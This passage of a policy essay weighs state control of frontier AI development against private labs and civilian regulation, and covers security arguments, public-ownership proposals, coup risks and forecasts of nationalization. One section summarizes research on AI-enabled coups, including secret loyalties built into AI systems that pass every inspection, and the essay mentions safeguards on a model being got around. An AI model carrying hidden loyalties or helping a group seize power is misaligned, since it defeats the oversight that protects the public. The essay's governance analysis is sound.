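The strongest practical reason to involve the state is to prevent the theft of model weights. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could hold out against a determined Chinese effort to steal its weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that stopping well-resourced states may be impossible without government help. For Aschenbrenner, adequate security would mean extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection of the data centres. He thinks the need for such security is enough on its own to require a government project. The RAND finding supports only the weaker claim that companies may need government help, which a government can provide by vetting staff and guarding buildings at several private companies.

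He also thinks that running a company should not entitle anyone to command superintelligence, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final authority over the nuclear arsenal. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the armed forces, so he thinks trusting a few chief executives with equivalent power would be the radical choice. Governments have constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, and in the United States these have lasted for centuries. The special governance structures of AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably thinking of OpenAI, where the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned within days.

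Even people who distrust the Pentagon can accept most of this argument. It shows that elected governments should have the final say over the most dangerous systems, but not that governments have to build those systems themselves. A regulator with statutory power to stop a training run would also put elected lawmakers above company executives.

Aschenbrenner's third reason is that competing labs will cut corners on safety. They might all be better off using some of their lead over China to solve safety problems, but none wants to slow down alone. A single project could decide to wait. He admits he isn't confident the government would handle such decisions competently, but recommends the project as the best of several bad options.

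### The case for public ownership

Many people want or expect state ownership for reasons that have little to do with Chinese spies. Alex Karp runs Palantir, a software company that sells to the armed forces. In June 2026 he said he had been warning other technology chiefs for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). One cause was anger about jobs, as technology companies had already laid off more than 142,000 people that year. A few months earlier, Altman had mused that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

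Politicians of both parties have taken up the idea of a public stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to collect shares in the companies through a tax on their stock. President Trump also has an ownership plan, which Mike Bloomberg opposes (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'*). Owning shares alone doesn't necessarily give the government any say over what the models do.

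The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes much further than shares in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urging the American left to take the AI companies from their owners without compensation. He specified that the owners should get nothing because many readers of his original column, published a few days earlier, thought he was asking for a bailout. One reader pointed out that France had paid its industrialists huge sums when it nationalized their companies in the 1980s.

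Ackerman argues that a handful of untrustworthy men control a technology that may destroy white-collar jobs and that some of its makers think could kill everyone. He scorns a bill Anthropic has drafted, which would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill the first 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he has a point that a company shouldn't choose the threshold.

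Ackerman proposes seizing AI companies under the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer includes a power to requisition property, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. He also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State, yet seizing them under this defence law would put them under the president who commands the Security State.

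Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) avoid this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) by giving the job to Congress. They think both companies may fail because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. If that happens, they argue, the government should split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The computing side would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated charges.

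These public laboratories would aim for useful products and stop trying to build AGI. This would be civilian ownership, close to the opposite of Aschenbrenner's project. The plan depends on a crash, but in June 2026 investors were talking about trillion-dollar valuations for both companies. Some readers of Schneier's blog objected that they didn't trust the current administration to run the laboratories for the public good.

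In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal would leave the private companies in place and have the government develop its own AI alongside them. They divide the AI industry into four layers: chips and other hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. The government would build its own data centres, train its own models on them, organize public data for the purpose and hire many more technical staff. The private companies would face rules like those for public utilities, to protect competition and prevent abuses of market power.

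Despite the title, they are answering the claim that America must leave its largest AI companies alone to beat China, not proposing a security project. They think depending on a few dominant firms is dangerous, and blame decades of outsourcing for leaving the government unable to judge what its contractors tell it. Officials who build models themselves would be harder to fool. Winter and Bullock expect the same benefit from hiring experts early, and it would help both a civilian regulator and a defence ministry.

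### What a centralized project would need

If the state does end up running a single project, how it is set up will matter a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance and drew up seven safety features for such a project. She takes no position on whether it should exist, but warns that one set up carelessly could harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

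1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff who disagree can have a surrogate argue for them, so that they stay anonymous.
2. **Pause protocols.** Leaders define in advance the risks that stop development, and engineers as well as managers can call an emergency halt. At fixed checkpoints the team has to make a positive case that continuing is safe.
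3. **Board oversight.** The expert board that Congress would set up decides whether an existing model gets more permissions, as well as whether to train a new one.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team estimates the probability of catastrophe, and different people manage the risks.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It tracks rival countries and prepares plans for events such as a theft of the weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
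6. **A verification project.** Researchers develop ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI, for instance with controls built into chips.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board limits how far AI systems may do AI research, and human oversight increases as they get faster.

She gives the most detail on the first. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. She also wants staff to report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level that would force a pause, so the leadership has time to think.

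These are sensible precautions against an accident, and against leaders who keep racing because nobody has told them to stop. They would do less against leaders who abuse the project, because the auditors, the risk team and the geopolitics division all work inside it. The board is the main exception, because its authority would come from Congress. The president would need Congress to pass the law granting that authority before the project became too powerful to bargain with.

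### Why one secret project could be worse than several private ones

In the 2024 research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the group Forethought offers a best guess that merging the Western AGI projects would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It also rejects the idea that a merger is inevitable.

One drawback of merging the labs is the loss of outside scrutiny. Rival companies employ people who understand the technology, and they have a commercial reason to expose each other's failures. After a merger, those people would all work for the same employer. Secrecy would reduce scrutiny further. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he could tell the public that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Ackerman could write about it. A researcher in Aschenbrenner's project would be constantly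 monitored and less free to leave, and much of what she knew would probably be classified.

Forethought doubts that formal safeguards could replace competition. A single project could, for example, let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, while a government monopoly would sell them only as long as its policy lasted. Forethought also asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances, and says it has seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

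A merger would have mixed effects on security, which is the main argument for it. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, though a very large one might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones together. It would also be a more tempting target. Foreign spies might attack it harder and sooner, and if they got in, they would have everything. Forethought thinks a merger would make theft harder but give a successful thief more, and can't say which matters more. Without a merger, the government could still require strong security at each company and help to provide it.

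A single project is also vulnerable to its own mistakes. If its leaders misjudge a safety test, no competitor is using a different method that might reveal the error. Supporters of a merger reply that each extra project is another chance for somebody to build a system that escapes human control, and that one bureaucratic project would move more slowly, which they would welcome. Both replies are reasonable, but they are much less persuasive if the government starts the project to beat China, because the project's leaders would then find it politically hard to stop.

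The most serious objection is that a few people could use the project to seize power. Past coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI much more advanced than today's could make seizing power easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that later pass every inspection. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to design weapons, break into military networks and plan the takeover.

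Aschenbrenner's case for a government chain of command rests partly on the fact that generals refuse illegal orders, and even dictators have always needed other people to carry out their wishes. If AI systems do the work of generals and their troops, somebody has to design those systems to refuse illegal orders. In a single secret project, those designers would answer to the leader they are meant to restrain.

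Davidson and colleagues judge that the risk of a coup is significantly higher when only one project is developing frontier AI. They advise governments to avoid centralizing development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any centralized project coup-proof.

However, they think the people most likely to plant secret loyalties are the leaders of AI projects, including chief executives who have replaced their own staff with AI. Several companies without oversight would therefore still be dangerous. Their remedies include more government oversight of the labs, technical experts who work for the legislature as well as the executive, and a rule that the armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier. None of these requires a merger, and a merger would leave the armed forces with only one supplier.

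## The case against both regulation and state control

Some free-market writers and technology investors reject both a civilian regulator and control by the security agencies. They think both rest on the same mistaken belief that AI is too dangerous or too important for ordinary markets and ordinary law. They argue that a country that accepts civilian regulation makes national-security control more likely. If so, q would be higher than p in the earlier inequality.

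People who oppose both regulation and state control give several reasons, each of which needs different evidence. They argue that light rules may grow into heavy ones, that warnings of catastrophe may frighten officials into taking control of AI, and that large companies may use regulation to shut out competitors.

### Thierer's argument

Adam Thierer gives the fullest version of this case in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He was responding to Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump officials were also discussing public stakes. He argues that both outright ownership and milder "partnerships" assume AI is too important to leave to competition and experiment.

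Thierer sees a market as a way of finding out what works, because many companies try different designs and nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. If officials own part of the industry, they must decide which companies and designs deserve support, and companies start competing for their favour. Innovation slows, and the United States gives up its main advantage over China. Because people read and rely on the text that AI models produce, controlling the companies also gives officials control over information.

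His best evidence is how officials have behaved recently. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, threatened to revoke licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. The second example is a problem for supporters of civilian oversight, because the commission is a civilian body with a statute, public procedures and judicial review, and its chairman could still use vague powers against critics of the president.

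Thierer gives weaker support for his claim that safety rules lead to state ownership. He counts licensing and compliance reviews as features of nationalization, and so assumes the connection he needs to prove. His main historical case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run the board, concluded that it protected existing airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. But after Congress abolished the board, the Federal Aviation Administration, which is Amodei's model for AI, continued to certify aircraft. Kahn's experience is a good argument against government control of prices and market entry, but a much weaker one against safety regulation.

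### Capture by the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, has long accused the biggest AI companies of wanting this. He said on a podcast that they wanted "a government-protected cartel" that nobody could enter without large teams of lawyers (Fortune, 2023).

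David Sacks, another venture capitalist, was the White House's "AI czar" until the spring of 2026 and still co-chairs the president's science council. He has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that takes his side. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted similar queues for new models.

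Anthropic answers that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. This is only a partial answer, because a start-up that grows past the threshold has to pay the full cost of complying just as it becomes a serious competitor.

Regulatory capture would be more plausible if incumbents had written the thresholds, if compliance took a much larger share of a newcomer's budget than of theirs, and if fewer companies reached the frontier after the rules took effect. The companies' positions are mixed evidence. Huo (2026), in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta had argued against excessive regulation. Nvidia's position is consistent with capture, since it sells chips and gains from having more customers. But if rules simply protected large AI developers,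 Meta should want them too.

Even a completely captured regulator, which does what the companies want, differs from a defence ministry that has taken control and tells the companies what to do. Capture could still make a takeover easier if it leaves fewer companies, because a government can command three companies more easily than fifty. According to Andreessen, the Biden administration planned something like this.

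### Andreessen's account of the Biden meetings

In November 2024 Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings that spring at which officials had explained their plans for AI. Grabien's transcript, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, quotes him summarizing the plans as "full government control" of a small number of large companies. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he told the journalist Bari Weiss that December that the officials had advised him not to back AI start-ups at all. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative group, quotes him as saying that the officials meant to wrap the chosen companies "in a government cocoon", protecting them from competition and telling them what to do.

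This is one participant's account, and he already expected the worst. In July 2024 he had said that Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI" (Fortune, 2024), although its requirements for AI developers were mainly about reporting. The same month his business partner, Ben Horowitz, described the White House's view more mildly. In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, he complained that officials were sure start-ups would be unimportant and only a few companies could field big models. Officials could predict this without wanting to forbid anyone to compete.

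Weiss later asked Sam Altman, who had attended meetings between AI companies and the administration, about Andreessen's claim. According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, Altman replied, "I don't think it's true," and said that nobody had proposed such an arrangement in those meetings. His denial isn't decisive either, because he may have attended different meetings and OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies. The Biden administration never restricted frontier development to a few chosen companies, so its actions don't support Andreessen's claim, but leaving office also ended its chance to carry out any such plan.

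### From light rules to heavy ones

Sacks described a slippery slope in November 2026, four days after the Democrats won control of Congress. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he expected Congress to create a federal AI department that would have to approve every frontier model. The department would withhold approval until developers dealt with its concerns, which would come to include "disinformation". The result would be "a surveillance and censorship state", though he didn't think the government would become the only one able to use the tools.

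Some politicians openly want the early steps toward state control. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown. A bill in the House would let the Homeland Security secretary suspend AI products. But these politicians are asking for strong powers directly, so refusing to pass a transparency law wouldn't take away their reasons or their votes.

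To show a slippery slope, critics of regulation have to show that a light rule made a heavy one easier to impose, perhaps by giving officials staff, information or legal authority they would otherwise have lacked, or by getting companies used to asking permission. It isn't enough that the heavy rule came later, because AI's growing abilities could explain both. Critics often cite the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that built nuclear weapons, but the events of summer 2026 offer a more direct test.

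On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to show certain advanced models to the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter, and by the end of the month OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Dean Ball, quoted in Techdirt, concluded that the voluntary order had in fact created a licensing system, and that even the officials running it didn't know what a company had to do to pass. In July Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). In September he called the voluntary review of a later model a "productive process" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

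This looks much like a slippery slope toward state control, but Commerce based its letter on the 2018 export law, so it could have sent the same letter without Trump's June order. Commerce also lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and a slide into state control should be harder to reverse. On the other hand, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which is language a licensing authority would use, though Congress had never created one.

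The pressure also began with an informal arrangement rather than a civilian statute. An arrangement with no published criteria and no right of appeal is easy to turn into an order. Supporters of civilian oversight could fairly cite the same events as a reason to write the criteria into law. In the autumn, senators of both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court.

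### Whether warnings bring the government in

Sacks also thinks the labs have frightened people into wanting state control. In securitization theory's terms, the labs make the securitizing move, and officials and voters are the audience. On 5 June 2026 he wrote that Sanders's plan for public ownership appealed even to conservatives, and he blamed this on AI executives who had dwelt on the technology's enormous risks. "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax," he added (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He still opposed the plan because he thought a "Central Government AI" could watch Americans, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour.

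Later that day Trump said he was discussing a "partnership" with the AI companies that would give the public a share. Gizmodo (2026) pointed out that Sacks's criticism applied to Trump as well. Spencer Ackerman's original column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, fits Sacks's account better. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and opens with Anthropic's proposed threshold for deaths and serious injuries.

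If Sacks is right, campaigning for regulation could be dangerous even if every bill fails. Advocates have to explain why rules are necessary, and their warnings could raise both p and q.

Supporters of early regulation can reply that declining to write rules did not prevent state intervention. The Trump administration had repealed Biden's AI order and favoured light regulation, yet in 2026 it used security powers against an AI company. Critics can respond that the labs' alarm caused the intervention and that the absence of rules played no part.

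The timing gives them some support. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said it would release only to selected customers because the model was so "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten days later Amodei discussed it with the White House chief of staff, according to Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026). Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that Vice President JD Vance was alarmed on a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies. By late May some officials wanted to regulate AI like a drug. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that if the government panicked now, it would probably impose harsher rules on the next models. Commerce sent its letter two weeks later.

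But the letter had more immediate causes. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. The Pentagon had also quarrelled with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons before Mythos appeared, and that dispute began without any warning of catastrophe.

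Some of the alarm was also justified. The UK AISI tested Mythos and found that it was a "step up" from earlier systems. Sacks himself said the danger was "more on the real side", and in June he described the model as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials would probably have learned what such models could do a little later, perhaps from an attack.

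September 2026 offers a fairly good test of whether warnings influence officials apart from the models themselves, because the warnings grew louder without an equally large change in what officials knew AI could do. Amodei called for regulation and a slower pace, and other AI chiefs backed him. Trump called the dangers "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reported. Warnings alone evidently weren't enough, although the approaching midterm elections gave the administration a reason to play them down. In the spring, officials seem to have reacted less to warnings than to a model that could break into computers, an ability the labs could not have hidden for long.

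### Leaving it to ordinary law, competition and design

Thierer recommends taxes and regulations that apply to every industry instead of special rules for AI. Sacks thinks AI companies are responsible for making their products safe and should make way for others if they can't. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Londono would keep the government's voluntary guidelines and CAISI's voluntary tests, so the state would still examine models before release. This is close to the arrangement that Ball thinks turned into licensing.

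Ordinary law works well when a harm is traceable and the company can pay for it. A business that expects lawsuits over bad medical advice has good reason to improve its chatbot. But no company could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic, and the threat of bankruptcy is the same whether a model kills a thousand people or a million. Competition lets customers leave a careless developer, but it also puts a careful developer at a disadvantage if it delays a release. Sacks says "every month counts" in the race with China, and the same is presumably true of the race between companies. He advises a worried lab to stop, but the first lab to do so would lose money.

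Relying on ordinary law also leaves the government's national-security powers intact, including the export statute that Commerce used in June. Keeping the state out of AI would require limiting those powers as well.

*How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, suggests that developers train models to respect individual liberty, so that officials cannot easily turn them against citizens. It borrows the idea from encryption and quotes Edward Snowden's advice to design systems without "a head that the state can point a gun at". But while encryption software can run on anybody's computer, a frontier model usually runs in a few large data centres, and its developer is a company that the government can find and pressure. Publishing the weights would solve that problem, but the government could then download the model and train the libertarian values out of it.

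## How likely is a government AGI project?

The lesser-evil argument depends partly on p, the chance of a security takeover without early regulation. The published forecasts cover slightly different events, either a US government AGI project or the nationalization of an American AI company. They range from 12 to 78 per cent, largely because the events differ.

### The workshop forecast

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is probably the most careful forecast on the subject. It draws on a three-hour online workshop in which eleven people were asked how likely a government AGI project is.

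Six of the eleven participants were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on American AI policy, with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. Each participant first made an estimate alone. Then they all saw each other's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 past American technologies, discussed their disagreements and gave a final estimate. The organizers averaged the final estimates and did not press anyone to agree.

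To make the question precise, they defined AIR-10 as an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks using only AI from 2022 or earlier and other teams one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which teams had the new system would then compare the results. AIR-10 is close to what Aschenbrenner means by AGI.

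The workshop counted a project as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and also acquires the finished model to use as it likes. If the White House got a daily report on a company's training run and had the power to halt it, but never did, the project wouldn't count, because the company would keep the model. A law that makes companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model wouldn't be enough either, because the government would have no say in the training. But a country with both the power to halt training and such a law might qualify. Many supporters of civilian regulation want the government to be able to stop a training run, so their reforms could meet one of the workshop's two conditions.

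Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10, assuming that somebody in the United States develops it by the end of 2035. The average was 34 per cent overall, 40 per cent among policy experts and 28 per cent among forecasters. These estimates are narrower than the chance that the US government will start an AGI project, because they exclude projects that start but lose to a private company. They also exclude takeovers after AIR-10 exists, and three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system once somebody else had built it.

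The report gives a 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent. Each participant gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. The interval is the average of those ranges, so its width shows how unsure the participants were of their own estimates.

They also divided the 34 per cent among five ways in which the government might lead.

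| Form of the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| One government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| The government takes over one company's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels one company to build it | 3% |

The 3 per cent in the last row is the chance that the government uses something like Title I of the Defense Production Act to make one company build AIR-10 in its own lab, and then acquires the model. The chance that the government will use the Act against an AI company for any purpose must be higher. If officials compelled two labs to work together, that would count as a consortium, and if they pressured a company into signing a contract, that would count as voluntary. So if the Pentagon's threats to Anthropic in February 2026 had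 produced a contract to build AIR-10, that contract would belong in the second row.

### Who would run it

If there were a government-led AGI project, participants estimated a 46 per cent chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it and a 54 per cent chance that another part of the government would. Four argued that national security would be the main reason to build AGI, so a security agency would probably run the project. Three mentioned the Pentagon's large budget. Others pointed out that the Energy Department has more supercomputers and more experience running laboratories with private partners, and that a military project might have to exclude the foreign researchers on whom the labs depend.

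Anderson-Samways and Delaney later used their historical cases to estimate a 77 per cent chance of military or intelligence control. The participants never saw this figure, which might have raised their answer.

Because the 46 per cent assumes a government-led project, one can multiply it by the 34 per cent:

0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16

The policy experts' averages give about a 21 per cent chance that a military or intelligence agency controls the project that builds the first AIR-10, assuming that somebody in the United States builds it by 2035. The forecasters' averages give about 11 per cent. Multiplying the 3 per cent for compulsion by 46 per cent in the same way would be a mistake, because the participants gave the 46 per cent for all government-led projects together, and a project that relied on compulsion might well be more likely than most to be under military or intelligence control.

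If p were 0.16 and a takeover did the 100 units of harm in the earlier invented example, the expected harm without early regulation would be 16 units. A regulator that itself did 5 units of harm would have to prevent almost a third of the expected harm to be worth having. But p is probably higher than 0.16. The workshop left out takeovers after AIR-10 and all security controls short of running the whole project, such as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. It also treated the Energy Department as civilian, although that department makes the country's nuclear warheads and could run an AGI project in secret. Finally, p is conditional on the country failing to regulate early, but participants weren't asked to assume that.

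### What three hours can support

The discussion changed very few minds. Participants' first answers accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in their final ones, and their intervals averaged about 50 percentage points wide at both the beginning and the end. Eleven people who disagree this much can't establish whether the true chance is 30 or 40 per cent. The organizers chose their method partly because it lets participants keep disagreeing. They warn that the intervals might need to be even wider, since only two studies support the accuracy of such exercises over long periods.

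The workshop is better evidence about which kinds of project are likely than about how likely a project is overall. Participants whose overall estimates differed widely still ranked the five forms similarly, rating a consortium or a willing contractor as more likely than anything coercive. The workshop also makes it hard to believe Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable, since even the policy experts, many with backgrounds in defence or intelligence, gave it less than an even chance.

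Past projects suggested a higher chance of a government-led AIR-10 than the participants forecast. By the organizers' count, the government had led 78 per cent of very expensive projects, 63 per cent of ambitious scientific and engineering ones, 57 per cent of technologies with both good and harmful uses, 40 per cent of technologies that spread through the whole economy, and 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs. A tool that gave these groups equal weight put the chance at 59 per cent. Eight participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but most only slightly.

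They were probably right not to move further, because the groups overlap and contain few cases. The data also record only who built something first. The aeroplane counts as private because the Wright brothers built the first one, but by the Second World War Boeing and Lockheed were building aircraft for the government. If AI follows that course, the workshop question will resolve as "private" even though the state takes control later.

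### Control by small steps

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a single merged project is less likely than a gradual build-up of smaller powers, but gives no probabilities.

One reason given for thinking a government AGI project unlikely is the size of the industry. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into AI, and several frontier labs were parts of companies each worth over $1 trillion, whose other businesses depended on the labs. Forcing the labs to merge would meet enormous resistance from shareholders and in court. American officials also tend to think that the country leads in AI because of competition, so they would worry that a merger would lose that lead. And the government could probably get what it wanted with less trouble.

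The first two reasons assume that officials remain fairly calm. If they came to believe that superintelligence was a year away and might decide a war, they would worry much less about share prices. Cheng and Katzke's third reason would still hold in a panic. A government that can control the military uses of AI and keep it from China doesn't gain much by also owning a chatbot business.

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of levers the government could use, from cybersecurity rules to taxes, and arrange most of them from mild to severe. For example, the government might first require a lab to list its main customers, then require identity checks, then require official approval of important sales, and finally make itself the only distributor. They expect the government to move to more severe measures as its security worries grow, but they don't say which set it will use first or when.

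They illustrate the idea with three invented crises. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away top researchers with enormous salaries, and the US government restricts researchers' travel and places officials in the labs. In 2029, China develops swarms of autonomous drones, and the government then requires security clearances, puts its own people on company boards and introduces permits for advanced chips. In 2035, a biotech start-up finds a way to design viruses that attack particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the company outright. This is the only crisis in which the state takes full ownership, and the company is small.

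The "soft nationalization" account is a sensible description of how governments usually behave, but it would be hard to prove wrong because its thirteen sets of levers cover nearly anything a government might do to an AI company. They include even ordinary contracts and safety inspections, so calling them all "soft nationalization" makes routine regulation sound like the start of a takeover.

### Prediction markets

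Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money on events, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. In September 2025, traders on its question *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave a 47 per cent chance of "hard" nationalization of some frontier AI company by January 2030, and 78 per cent for at least the "soft" kind.

Hard nationalization means that the federal government gets majority ownership and voting rights, or that it exercises comprehensive control, for example by making all staff federal employees and classifying all research. Soft nationalization requires only that the government do at least one listed thing in two of three categories:

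- **Management.** It places permanent officials with broad oversight authority in the company, appoints two or more voting directors, or has to approve executives.
- **Operations.** It licenses large training runs, has to approve every foreign customer, or requires security clearances for some researchers, among other possibilities.
- **Finance.** It holds shares with a veto over major decisions, owns more than 25 per cent of the votes, or caps or shares in the profits.

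A civilian safety law could easily meet this test. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei suggested on 30 November 2026 that the government should be able to block training and that evaluators should be embedded in labs. If Congress made these evaluators permanent government officials and required a licence for large training runs, the traders would have to call the result soft nationalization, even if the criteria were public and decisions could be appealed in court. The 78 per cent therefore includes both the outcome that supporters of civilian oversight want and the one they fear.

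Other questions use looser rules. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires only that the government assume "ownership or control" of a major lab, and stood at 23 per cent in September 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the 47 per cent for hard nationalization, which seems stricter. The hard-nationalization question allows one more year and covers any company that spends more than $10 million on the computing power to train a model, but these differences seem too small to explain a probability twice as high.

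Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* does not count a relationship like the one between the government and its military contractors as nationalization. The government project Aschenbrenner predicts for 2027 or 2028 might take that form, so his prediction could come true even if this question resolved as "no". On a related Manifold question, traders gave a 32 per cent chance that the government will nationalize OpenAI or apply the Defense Production Act to it by mid-2030. That is about ten times the workshop's figure for compulsion, because a much smaller use of the Act would be enough for a "yes".

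Forecasts have been lower on questions about who builds the first AGI. In December 2024, before Trump returned to office, 69 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 12 per cent chance that the developer would be part of a nationalized organization (*Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*). Some other forecasts come from very few people. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), a version of the hard-and-soft question, had two participants almost a year after it opened.

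Narrow forecasting questions are easier to judge, but their answers can still be disputed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* asked about controls that would "explicitly target frontier AI model development" and take effect between November 2025 and July 2026. The Commerce Department's June letter restricted two finished models from one company, so one could argue for either yes or no.

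Prediction-market prices can also jump without any change in the law. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* describes a market on whether the US government would take a stake in OpenAI. The price rose from 14 to 64 per cent within days, mostly because of statements by politicians and executives. A similar market on Anthropic had fallen from 26 to 16 per cent in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027*.

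### Altman and Karp

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of Palantir both discussed nationalization in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Futurism reports that Altman mused that a government AGI project might be better, but added that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Karp told a conference that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, nationalization would obviously follow. Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media.

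Karp and Altman both know officials who might make such a decision, so their opinions are some evidence. But Karp's company benefits if AI companies cooperate with the armed forces, and he was warning companies that might not. Altman had just made his agreement with the Pentagon and had investors to reassure. Neither gave a probability or a date.

### What had happened by December 2026

By early December 2026, the government had used or tried several of Cheng and Katzke's levers.

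| Set of levers | From mild to severe | Publicly known US action |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring, inspections, officials inside the company | Voluntary tests before release |
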